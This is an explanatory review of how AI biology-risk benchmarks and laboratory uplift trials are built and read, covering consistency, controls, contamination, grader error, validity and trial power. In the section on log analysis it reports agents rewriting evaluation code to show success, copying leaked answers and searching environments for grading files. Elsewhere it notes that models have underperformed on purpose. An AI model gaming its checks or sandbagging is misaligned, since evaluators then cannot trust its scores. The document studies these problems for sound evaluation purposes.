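*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's success on a single try can differ from its success across repeated tries. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. For the least consistent model, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every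 time was 80 points.

Part of the fall comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so their figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

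Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. This is a reason for caution about text-only virology scores, because a model that correctly interprets a written description of dying cells may still misread a photograph of them. In the current test, 172 of the 279 questions need an image.

For a dangerous-capability claim, the choice between the average score and the best of several attempts depends on whether the user can recognise a good answer. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit works, so one success in several tries may be enough. A beginner in a laboratory may not realise that an instruction was wrong until the experiment fails, and perhaps not even then. In one test in the Beam report, models had to get DNA sequences past screening software. Beam's average score was 27.9%,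 eleventh among 13 models, but its best of three attempts averaged 51.6%, which put it fifth. Beam would therefore be more useful than its average suggests to someone who could pick out the best attempt.

Models that are about equally likely to get a task right at least once in several attempts can also differ in consistency. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models attempted each of 161 tasks on interpreting scientific images three times, and some that were similar on the first measure differed in how often they were right all three times. The leader, a version of Google's Gemini 4, was right all three times on 103 tasks, or 64%.

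A model's score can also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores how far models' invented creatures depart from familiar ones, rewording the prompt changed a model's score by a median of 1.21 points out of 10 and only partly preserved the ranking of models. Creative tasks may be more sensitive to wording than questions with fixed answers, but evaluators can easily check how sensitive their own test is by rewording a sample of its questions and testing the model again.

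A score can also go out of date while the model keeps its name, so a refusal score needs a test date. The BioTIER benchmark measures which of 542 biology requests, some hazardous and some harmless, a model refuses. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows mostly flat results between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless requests to answering 57%.

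### Who should score high, and who should score low

In a laboratory, a positive control is a sample that should give a positive result, and a negative control is one that should not. If either gives an unexpected result, something is wrong with the test. For a benchmark, experts can serve as the positive control. The negative control can be non-experts or a strategy that requires no knowledge, such as always giving the most common answer.

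Always giving the same answer is an easy strategy to check, and it sometimes scores surprisingly well. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the best constant answer to each of its thirteen tasks scores 36.7% on average. The strongest model scored 51.5% and people scored 70.0%, so the model covered less than half the gap between the constant-answer score and the human score. On one task the constant answer scored 77% and people only 63.3%, so a high score on that task is not evidence of spatial reasoning.

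In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), the fifth question was meant to be harder than the fourth, but every model did better on the fifth. The fifth had fewer possible answers, so always giving the most common one scored 41.4%, against 27.5% on the fourth. The scores matched the intended order of difficulty only after a correction for this difference.

The Virology Capabilities Test is well protected against guessing. Each question in its multiple-choice version has between four and ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks all the correct statements and no others. Four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so random guessing succeeds at most about 6% of the time.

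The same rule makes the gap between experts and models look larger. Suppose a question has seven statements and an expert judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The expert gets the whole question right 21% of the time (0.8⁷), which matches the experts' actual score on the text-only questions. Under the same assumptions, a model needs to judge about 91% of statements correctly to reach Beam's 52%. A score two and a half times the experts' could therefore reflect 91% accuracy on individual statements, compared with the experts' 80%.

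A score of 22% is still oddly low for a positive control. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer in the key represents a consensus among a few virologists, and individual virologists are worse at finding that consensus than it had expected. Models may be better at it because they have learned from the writing of the whole field. That would be a real advantage for a user, because virologists solve such problems by asking several colleagues. But relying on a consensus also means that the test partly measures agreement with the people who wrote the key. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the key, and it wondered how to measure progress once expert knowledge "stops being a reliable yardstick".

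Expert baselines also have more ordinary weaknesses. On two of the biology benchmarks in the Beam report, the experts answered only questions in their own fields, while the models answered everything. SecureBio's comparison of o3 with each virologist on that person's own questions was fairer. Some baselines rest on very few people. The 83.7% human score on SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, comes from nine participants. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduces a set of abstract visual puzzles, points out that human scores also vary with motivation, time limits and the interface. In AlienBench, people recruited online scored below the worst model, which is weak evidence of how a science-fiction writer would do.

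### Scores that are too high

Contamination means that a model saw a test's questions or answers during training, so it may remember an answer that it couldn't have worked out. Evaluators can protect against this by writing new questions and keeping them private. OpenAI did this for Bio-Probe, a test in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that seven academics supplied 21 experimental results from 2025 or 2026 that they had not yet shared publicly. The model can't have memorised unpublished results, but a score based on only 21 of them is imprecise. If Bio-Probe marked answers right or wrong, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of 21 percentage points.

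Private questions are not enough when the model is an agent, meaning that it can take actions such as searching the web, running programs and editing files. An agent can reach a right answer in ways the evaluator never considered. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of agents' logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent received, did and produced. They compared what they found with reports from organisations that test AI models, including the UK's AI Security Institute, and collected cases like these:

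- In a cybersecurity benchmark, where agents have to break into a system to find a hidden string of text, some found the string in online write-ups of the challenge.
- Web-browsing agents that were supposed to research a question found the benchmark's own dataset online and copied the answers.
- Agents fixing bugs in software looked up later versions of the code, in which people had already fixed the bug.
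- An agent that was supposed to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper read text files instead of running the analysis.
- Some agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success whatever they had done.

Kirgis and colleagues accept that these successes show some capability, possibly an important one. A real attacker would also look up the answer, but the published solution to a practice challenge won't help anyone break into a company that has no published solution. An agent that rewrites its grader may have shown some hacking skill, though not the skill that the test was scoring. You can't tell from a pass mark alone whether the agent solved the challenge, looked up the answer or rewrote the grader.

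The Beam report includes such a check for its biology tests. In a task on designing DNA fragments, Beam and another model, Inkling 1T, searched the test environment for files that might contain hidden instructions, grading rules or expected answers. They found nothing that could have helped. GLM-5.2 got a perfect score without searching, so the searching probably doesn't explain the high scores on that task.

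Graders make mistakes too, especially when the grader is another AI model. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three experts and an AI judge to rate conversations about chemical and biological topics. The experts agreed closely with one another, and the judge ranked the conversations in a roughly similar order. But on a 100-point scale, the judge rated models' resistance to manipulation 23.8 points higher than the experts did, and the usability of their harmful answers 18.4 points higher. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. A capability threshold needs an absolute measure, so a developer who relied on such a judge would first have to correct its scores against human ratings.

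### Scores that are too low

A faulty answer key usually lowers scores. *HLE-Verified* (2026) is a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions. It cites an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, which found that about 30% of the original's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. If so, a model that always gave the true answer would score only about 70% on those questions. A score well above 70% would be suspicious, because the model would have to reproduce the key's mistakes.

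Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, which simulates an airline's customer-service desk in 50 tasks. They looked for tasks that almost no agent completed, and especially for tasks on which better agents failed more often. They had AI judges flag likely errors and then checked every task by hand. Half of the tasks were faulty. Nine had an expected answer that broke the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

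They then measured how often 13 models completed a task correctly in all five of five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies a rate of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, as one would expect if they were impossible. But a search that starts from failures could also remove some tasks that are merely hard, and people disagree about which are which. A team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 tasks, and the two teams agreed on 41 of the 50.

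Many false low scores come from poor elicitation. GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% on a cybersecurity test is an extreme case, but Kirgis and colleagues collected several smaller examples. Researchers at Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing software packages that the standard set-up lacked. In many evaluations, tool-use errors account for half or more of the failed tasks. One benchmark underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% because of a scoring bug, and another underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% because its marking was too strict.

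Even the answer format can affect a score. On three of the biology tests in the Beam report, the instructions used a placeholder word that began with a dollar sign to show where the answer should go. Models were supposed to replace the whole word with the letters of their chosen options. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the software treated their answers as missing until Beam's developers removed the sign for every model. Without this fix, which did not relax the marking, some models would have appeared to know less virology than they did.

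Budgets are harder to fix because there is no obvious place to stop. One analysis of cybersecurity tests found that performance kept rising up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), with each tenfold increase adding roughly the same amount. A test that stops at one million tokens can therefore understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do. Publishing scores at several budgets helps readers see whether performance is levelling off.

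Evaluators also have to decide how to count attempts that run out of time. Beam passed 23 of 28 completed attempts at designing DNA fragments, or 82.1%. Two more attempts hit the time limit, and the report excludes them. Counting them as failures lowers the score to 76.7%.

A refusal can lower a model's score even when the model knows the answer. The Beam report counts refusals as wrong answers in the Virology Capabilities Test. For World-Class Biology, it gives scores with and without refusals. Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and its score rises from 37.9% to 39.8% when refusals are left out. Scores that leave out refusals are not quite comparable between models, because each model refuses different questions and the remaining ones may be easier or harder.

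It is better to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing the same underlying model with several sets of safeguards, including an unreleased version with no biological safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 likewise describes using a version with reduced safety training to test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. SecureBio's tests also found that, with the outer filters off, an early version of the model rarely refused to help get DNA past screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time.

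The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models can now more often tell a test from real use. Some have also underperformed on purpose. A model may therefore have a capability despite a low score, even when the evaluator has done everything else right.

A low score can also understate what a model can do in use. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that fails several parts of a task may be able to learn them from material a user provides.

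### Whether the test covers what its name promises

A score can be precise, repeatable and free of cheating but still measure something narrower than the evaluation's title suggests. Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies their methods to AI.

The first step is to ask whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something one can measure directly, such as accuracy on questions from a particular textbook. A construct is an abstract quality, such as mathematical reasoning, that one can only infer from other things. "The model answers 52% of these virology questions correctly" is about a criterion, while "The model can give expert help in a virology laboratory" is about a construct. The further a claim goes beyond what was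 measured, the more evidence it needs, so the second claim needs more than the first.

Content validity is the extent to which a test covers all the relevant cases. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical methods and troubleshooting, and all the methods are standard ones that researchers use every day for good purposes. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology and a small amount of virology it considered too hazardous. The test also doesn't cover buying equipment, handling a pipette or spreading a virus, so it can support a claim about troubleshooting advice but is weak evidence about the ability to make a weapon from start to finish.

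Criterion validity is how well a score agrees with a trusted standard or predicts a later outcome. For the virology test, the obvious standard is how well people do laboratory work with the model's help. Early results from such work were much less impressive than the model's test scores.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the intended quality, all of it and nothing else. One sign is that different tests of the same quality agree. The Beam report gives results on six biology tests, all with the same 13 models:

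| Test | Number of questions or tasks | Beam's score | Best score | Beam's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 48.5% | 59.3% | 8th |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 37.9% | 47.9% | 8th |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 | 52.0% | 56.4% | joint 3rd |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 61.0% | 61.0% | 1st |
| Designing DNA fragments | 10 | 82.1% | 100% | 11th |
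| Getting DNA past screening | 10 | 27.9% | 46.2% | 11th |

Beam ranks first among these models on the pathogen test but near the bottom on the DNA tasks. Some of this difference is noise, because the top five models on the pathogen test are within one point of each other and the margin of error is almost ten points. But the pattern also suggests that answering questions about viruses and carrying out a computer task with DNA are partly different abilities. Anthropic judges biological capability from a portfolio of evaluations, which is sensible because a single test can give a misleading ranking.

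The other sign of construct validity is that a test can distinguish the intended quality from similar ones. A model might do well on a virology quiz because it is good at exams, for example at spotting which statements sound as if a careful question-writer wrote them. Evaluators could check this by showing the model the statements without the description of the experiment. A model that was relying on its knowledge of virology should then do much worse.

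Salaudeen and colleagues also list external validity, which is whether results carry over to other settings, and consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using the test. The virology scores in the Beam report come from single questions without tools, while a real user could exchange messages with a model for weeks. Using a test can also have legal effects, since the European Union's AI Act includes benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

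SecureBio argues for a broader reading of its test. It partly agrees with a possible objection, that only someone with expertise could ask such detailed questions. But it replies that tutorials, manuals and AI models can bring a person to the point where they get stuck, and that the test consists of the problems virologists think are most likely to stop people. This is plausible for someone who has noticed the problem and can describe it, but the test can't measure how often beginners get that far.

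Salaudeen and colleagues stress that evidence too weak to support a broad claim may still be good support for a narrow one. The virology scores are good evidence that models can pick out the advice virologists would agree on. Someone who needs that advice and can act on it would benefit from the model.

### When a test stops separating models

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high, or so close together, that they no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher described many biology evaluations as "pretty much saturated".

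A test can lose its ability to show that a model is below expert level while scores are still well below 100%. In the Beam report, for example, all 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, with scores between 48.3% and 61%. The models still get many questions wrong, but the answer key may be wrong on some of those, in which case even a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%. To find out, experts would have to re-examine the questions that the best models miss.

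A test can also be too easy to measure the highest levels of ability. According to ARC-AGI-2, very able people could solve more than 97% of the puzzles in the previous version without much effort, so that version could not measure the upper range of human ability. A biology test has the same problem if its hardest questions are at the level of a good PhD student but the claim is that an AI could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists in the world.

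Once a test is saturated, the next model's score will provide little information, so developers need harder questions, longer tasks or trials with people. Saturation doesn't mean that the capability has stopped growing or that it has reached a dangerous level.

### Why knowledge, refusal and harmfulness need separate scores

A model can score low when a tester asks it for dangerous information either because it lacks the information or because it refuses to share it. A model that has the information becomes dangerous if someone finds a way around its refusals. The difference matters most for open-weight models such as Beam, because the developer can't control what people do with their copies.

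The FUSE framework gives a model separate scores for three stages of misuse. Jin and colleagues assume an attacker who has general scientific literacy but no specialist knowledge, and who can only send messages to the model. The knowledge score is based on multiple-choice questions and adjusted statistically for their difficulty. The defence score measures how well the model resists an AI agent that tries to persuade it to help over several rounds. The harm score measures how usable the model's answers are when it does comply, not whether anyone is injured as a result. Jin and colleagues always report the harm score with the share of requests that the model did not answer.

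One study tested twelve commercial models released over 41 months. Knowledge rose within every family of models, but defence improved in only some families. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in defence, and when the most resistant models did comply, their answers were no less usable than those of other models. Filters outside the model silently blocked up to 78.6% of requests, and a careless evaluator could mistake these blocks for the model's own defence.

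The correlations between the three scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, which Jin and colleagues take as evidence that the scores measure different things. This evidence is weak because it comes from only twelve models. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the highest correlation runs from about zero to 0.86. The case for separate scores depends more on what happens when they are combined.

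The right way to score a model's answers to dangerous requests depends on how many times an attacker can try. Suppose one model answers 2% of dangerous requests, with answers rated 80 out of 100 for usability, and another answers half of them, with answers rated 30. Averaged over all requests, the first scores 1.6 and the second 15, which makes the first look much safer. But if an attacker can keep asking, and each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, a hundred attempts have an 87% chance of getting at least one answer from the first model, and that answer is the more dangerous kind. The average is a better guide if the company bans people after a few suspicious requests.

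### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge whether a score measures the capability only if the developer or evaluator publishes enough detail. For hazardous topics, the developer or evaluator may have to show some of that detail to outside reviewers in confidence.

| What the report should give | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model, the date, and which safeguards were on | Whether the result applies to the model that people can use |
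| The version of the test, the number of questions, any that evaluators left out, and any related groups | How wide the margin of error is |
| The exact prompt, the number of runs, and the rates of succeeding at least once and every time | Whether the model is reliable or occasionally lucky |
| Scores for experts, non-experts and a mindless strategy, with the number of people and their time and tools | Whether a high score requires the capability at all |
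| When the authors wrote the questions, who has seen them, and whether the model could search the web | Whether the model remembered or looked up the answers |
| How many logs reviewers read, and what shortcuts and broken tasks they found | Whether passes and failures were genuine |
| How the grader worked, how often experts agreed with it, and known errors in the key | Whether the score is usable as an absolute number |
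| Tools, extra training and limits on time and tokens, with scores at several budgets | How much more an attacker might get out of the model |
| Refusals, unfinished attempts and wrong answers, counted separately | Whether a low score reflects ignorance, caution or a time limit |
| The capability in the claim, and the parts of it that the test leaves out | How far the claim goes beyond the evidence |

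## Testing whether AI helps people in a biology laboratory

Researchers run uplift trials to find out how much of a model's knowledge reaches the person using it, which a written test can't measure. Two groups attempt the same task with the same tools, but only one group also has the AI model. The researchers then compare how many people in each group succeed.

The largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. It was run by Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. For eight weeks they worked four hours a day on five tasks, with nobody to teach them.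 The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks approximate making a virus from its genetic sequence.

### How to build an uplift trial

People who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't, for example by being more motivated or better with computers. Random assignment removes such differences, apart from those that arise by chance. In Active Site's trial, an independent statistician assigned 77 people to work with AI and 76 to work without it, using a public source of random numbers so that others could check the assignment. Everyone had already taken the same four-hour course on using AI.

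The internet group could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific papers, and could read online forums but not post in them. The organisers blocked email, chat and all AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI group had the same resources plus the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The trial therefore measured what AI adds to ordinary internet research by someone working alone. A real novice who could ask a friend or a forum for advice might gain less from AI.

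Participants know whether they have an AI model, but researchers can hide this from the people who score the results. Two couriers who had no part in the scoring collected the samples, which were labelled only with a code, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before testing them. This protects against biased scoring, but people in the internet group may still try less hard because they feel unfairly treated.

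The trial had five tasks with many steps, and anyone who looks at enough results will find one that favours AI by chance. Hong and colleagues therefore registered a single primary outcome before participants started: whether a person completed all three core tasks. After the trial, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original amount, because participants had received too little material to make more. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before they learned who was in which group, so they could not have chosen them to favour either group.

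The trial left out some of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied a working laboratory, and participants picked their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, instead of buying them. They also did the tasks separately, without carrying one product through from start to finish. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the large AI developers, was one of three funders and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

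### Results of the eight-week trial

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table gives the results for each task, along with the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Rates assumed in planning, without and with AI |
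|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | – |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 53% and 58% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 58.5% and 85.5% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 42% and 63% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | – |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 18.8% and 40.4% |

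The clearest sign of benefit was in growing cells, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur 5.9% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant, at 79.7% with AI against 62.5% without.

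There are two reasons to be cautious about that second figure. Having AI may affect who keeps attending, so the people who stayed are no longer divided purely at random. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without tightening the significance threshold, and four independent tests have a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Still, people with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average and with fewer attempts, so a real effect on this task is more likely than not.

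Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, is 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. For completing all three core tasks, the estimated multiplier is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it carries less weight than the primary outcome.

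The researchers also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. At every step except the last step of assembling DNA, 21 of 22 in all, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because people must pass the earlier steps of a task to reach the later ones, so a small early lead carries over. An analysis that takes the order of the steps into account gives a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The trial lasted eight weeks, which was too short to show whether an attacker with more time could turn that lead into a finished product.

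### What the trial could have detected

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will give a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number of people each group needs:

n = [1.645 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI, p₂ is the rate with AI, and p̄ is the average of the two. 1.645 sets the significance level at 5% (testing only for a benefit of AI), and 1.282 sets the power at 90%. With the planned rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, the formula gives 75 people per group, which is how Active Site arrived at about 150 in total.

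The planned rates were far too high, mainly because assembling DNA and producing the virus turned out to be much harder than the pilot work suggested. Outsiders also guessed too high. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists before the results were in. Their median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it, and virologists were further off than people with a good forecasting record. (After seeing the results, the respondents slightly lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak.)

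When hardly anyone succeeds, one or two people can change the result of the comparison. With a success rate of 6.6% without AI and about 76 people per group, the formula gives a required success rate with AI of about 23%, or three and a half times as high, for a 90% chance of a significant result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of a significant result if AI doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and about a 73% chance if AI tripled the odds.

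Given five successes in the internet group, the AI group needed at least 13 out of 77 for the difference to be significant under the test that Hong and colleagues used. With 12 successes, the AI group's rate would have been 2.4 times the internet group's, but the main finding would still have been that AI made no significant difference.

Based on the confidence interval, AI could have added at most about 7 percentage points to the success rate, which rules out the 21.6-point increase the trial was planned to detect. The interval for the risk ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, also excludes the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of the smallest effect that matters for safety. If AI had had a fivefold effect, a trial with these numbers would have had about a 99% chance of detecting it. But the interval includes both a doubling and a halving of the success rate. For 90% power to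 detect a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need about 350 people in each group.

The trial was therefore too small to detect a doubling, but it was large enough to count against the claim that the models of mid-2025 make novices at least five times as likely to succeed. However, Hong and colleagues had not set a fivefold bound in advance, as a proper equivalence test requires. The trial also leaves open whether at least 10% of novices would succeed with those models, because the 95% interval for the AI group's success rate runs from 2% to about 13%.

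The averages also don't show how unevenly people succeeded. In the internet group, 14 people assembled the DNA and nine produced the virus. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, one or two people would have done both, but five did. People who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed at growing cells. This matters for risk because the most capable would-be attackers are more dangerous than the average one, and a trial of 153 people includes only a few people that capable.

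### Larger effects on computer-based tasks

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect. Novices attempted eight sets of biology tasks that can be done entirely on a computer, including the Virology Capabilities Test and World-Class Biology. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the eight sets with the internet but no AI, and novices with AI scored higher than the experts on three of those four.

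A ratio can look large because the starting point is low. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so people with AI still got most of the answers wrong. Those rounded figures give a ratio of about 3.4, so the published ratio presumably includes some statistical adjustment. Several of the tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, use all-or-nothing marking, which lowers everyone's scores, including experts'.

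The design was also weaker than Active Site's. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions over two months, switching between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern. Each answered many questions, so the study provides plenty of data on these ten people but little on novices in general. Another 47 people with science and programming backgrounds usually did one long task each. Some participants in both groups had experience testing AI models or writing prompts, which most novices lack. A few participants found questions from two public benchmarks online.

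These weaknesses probably don't explain the whole gap between the two trials. Better AI can't explain it either, because both trials used models of the same generation, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. A model's output can be the answer to a computer-based task, but in a laboratory a person still has to carry out the model's instructions and may not discover an error until an experiment fails days later.

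As another sign of this, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them. A participant would often have done better by pasting the question into a good model and copying out the answer than by trying to contribute. The 4.16 mostly measures the models' own ability, minus whatever people lost by asking badly or overruling a correct answer. It is good evidence that novices can now get expert-level answers to written questions, but not that they can use those answers in a laboratory.

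### A ten-person pilot and trials with experts

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller test of practical skill at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein, which takes about three days. Five had internet access, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

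On the first attempt, three of the five participants with AI finished, compared with one of the five using the internet without AI. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had finished, and chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. If AI made no difference, the first-attempt gap would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. With one success in the internet group, even four out of five in the AI group would not have been statistically significant. Staff helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed any difference between the groups.

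Romero-Severson and colleagues call for larger uplift studies that record in detail how people use the model and where they go wrong. The purpose would not be to reach statistical significance, because they argue that people's aptitude and motivation vary too much for significance tests to make sense in these studies. Their best example comes from an earlier version of the set-up, in which participants could show the model their equipment on video. The model repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. A success rate would not have revealed this error, which also suggests a possible safeguard. Models could refuse to give instructions for operating particular laboratory equipment.

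Detailed observation explains more than a pass rate does. But researchers use random assignment and large groups to deal with differences between people, and a significance test takes those differences into account. Without that test, they can describe how people used a model but can't tell whether a gap between the groups is due to more than chance. A developer deciding on safeguards needs to know both how people used the model and whether the gap is real.

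Romero-Severson and colleagues also want a task that almost nobody in the comparison group can finish, because otherwise AI has no room to improve on that group's results. This works if the AI makes a real difference. With no successes among 76 people in the comparison group, five among 77 people with AI would have been statistically significant. But if the task is nearly impossible for both groups, the trial can't distinguish a useless model from a fairly helpful one.

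Developers' own trials have mostly tested planning. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with access to a version of Claude that had no safeguards and some without, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, the results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

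Anthropic has since run a trial with experts, described in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the work. The groups were small, with six people using only the internet, ten using Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve using Mythos Preview.

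People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the internet group. They averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would treat an average below 1.8 as notable. Every procedure had at least two critical failures. In an earlier trial, people with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, which was better than the Opus 4.6 group. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful, but with ten people per group and slightly different conditions, the difference could just as easily be due to chance.

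In a second trial, ten PhD biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological event. Graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model and was likely to work. The trial had no comparison group working without AI, so graders had to judge how much the model had contributed. More than a dozen specialists tested the model separately and gave it a median uplift score of 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time.

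All of this concerns written work. Anthropic points out that a large gap remains between having a procedure, even a perfect one, and carrying it out. The evidence therefore leaves out the combination most likely to succeed, an expert using AI in a laboratory. Researchers have tested novices in the laboratory, and Anthropic has tested experts on written tasks.

### Hands-on skill, wrong advice or poor prompting

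People have argued since February about why models that beat virologists on written tests helped novices so little in the laboratory. One explanation is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. A beginner can read how to keep cells free of contamination and still contaminate them. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests that they often needed to see a technique rather than read about it.

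The results for the separate tasks don't fit this explanation very well. Growing cells depends on sterile habits and a trained eye, but more than half of the people without AI managed it, and AI seems to have helped most with this task. Assembling DNA involves a lot of computer work, where a model should be most useful, but it was the only task on which the AI group did worse.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined that task for SecureBio and the research institute RAND. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces from 17 DNA fragments and a suitable way to join them. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 people in the AI group requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so it looked as if nearly four in five had failed because of poor hands-on work.

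But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their final attempt. Of the 60 people who requested any materials, 27 used a wrong combination of fragments, and four more had the right fragments but the wrong method. That left only 29 people with a workable plan before the hands-on step, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the 56.

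The recount greatly weakens the case that poor manual skill was the main obstacle in this task. Some of that case remains, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. The 41% success rate among those 29 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 59%. It may overestimate how often the other participants would have succeeded with a workable plan, since people who worked out the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Measuring how much the wrong plans reduced uplift would require comparing these figures with the same count for the internet group.

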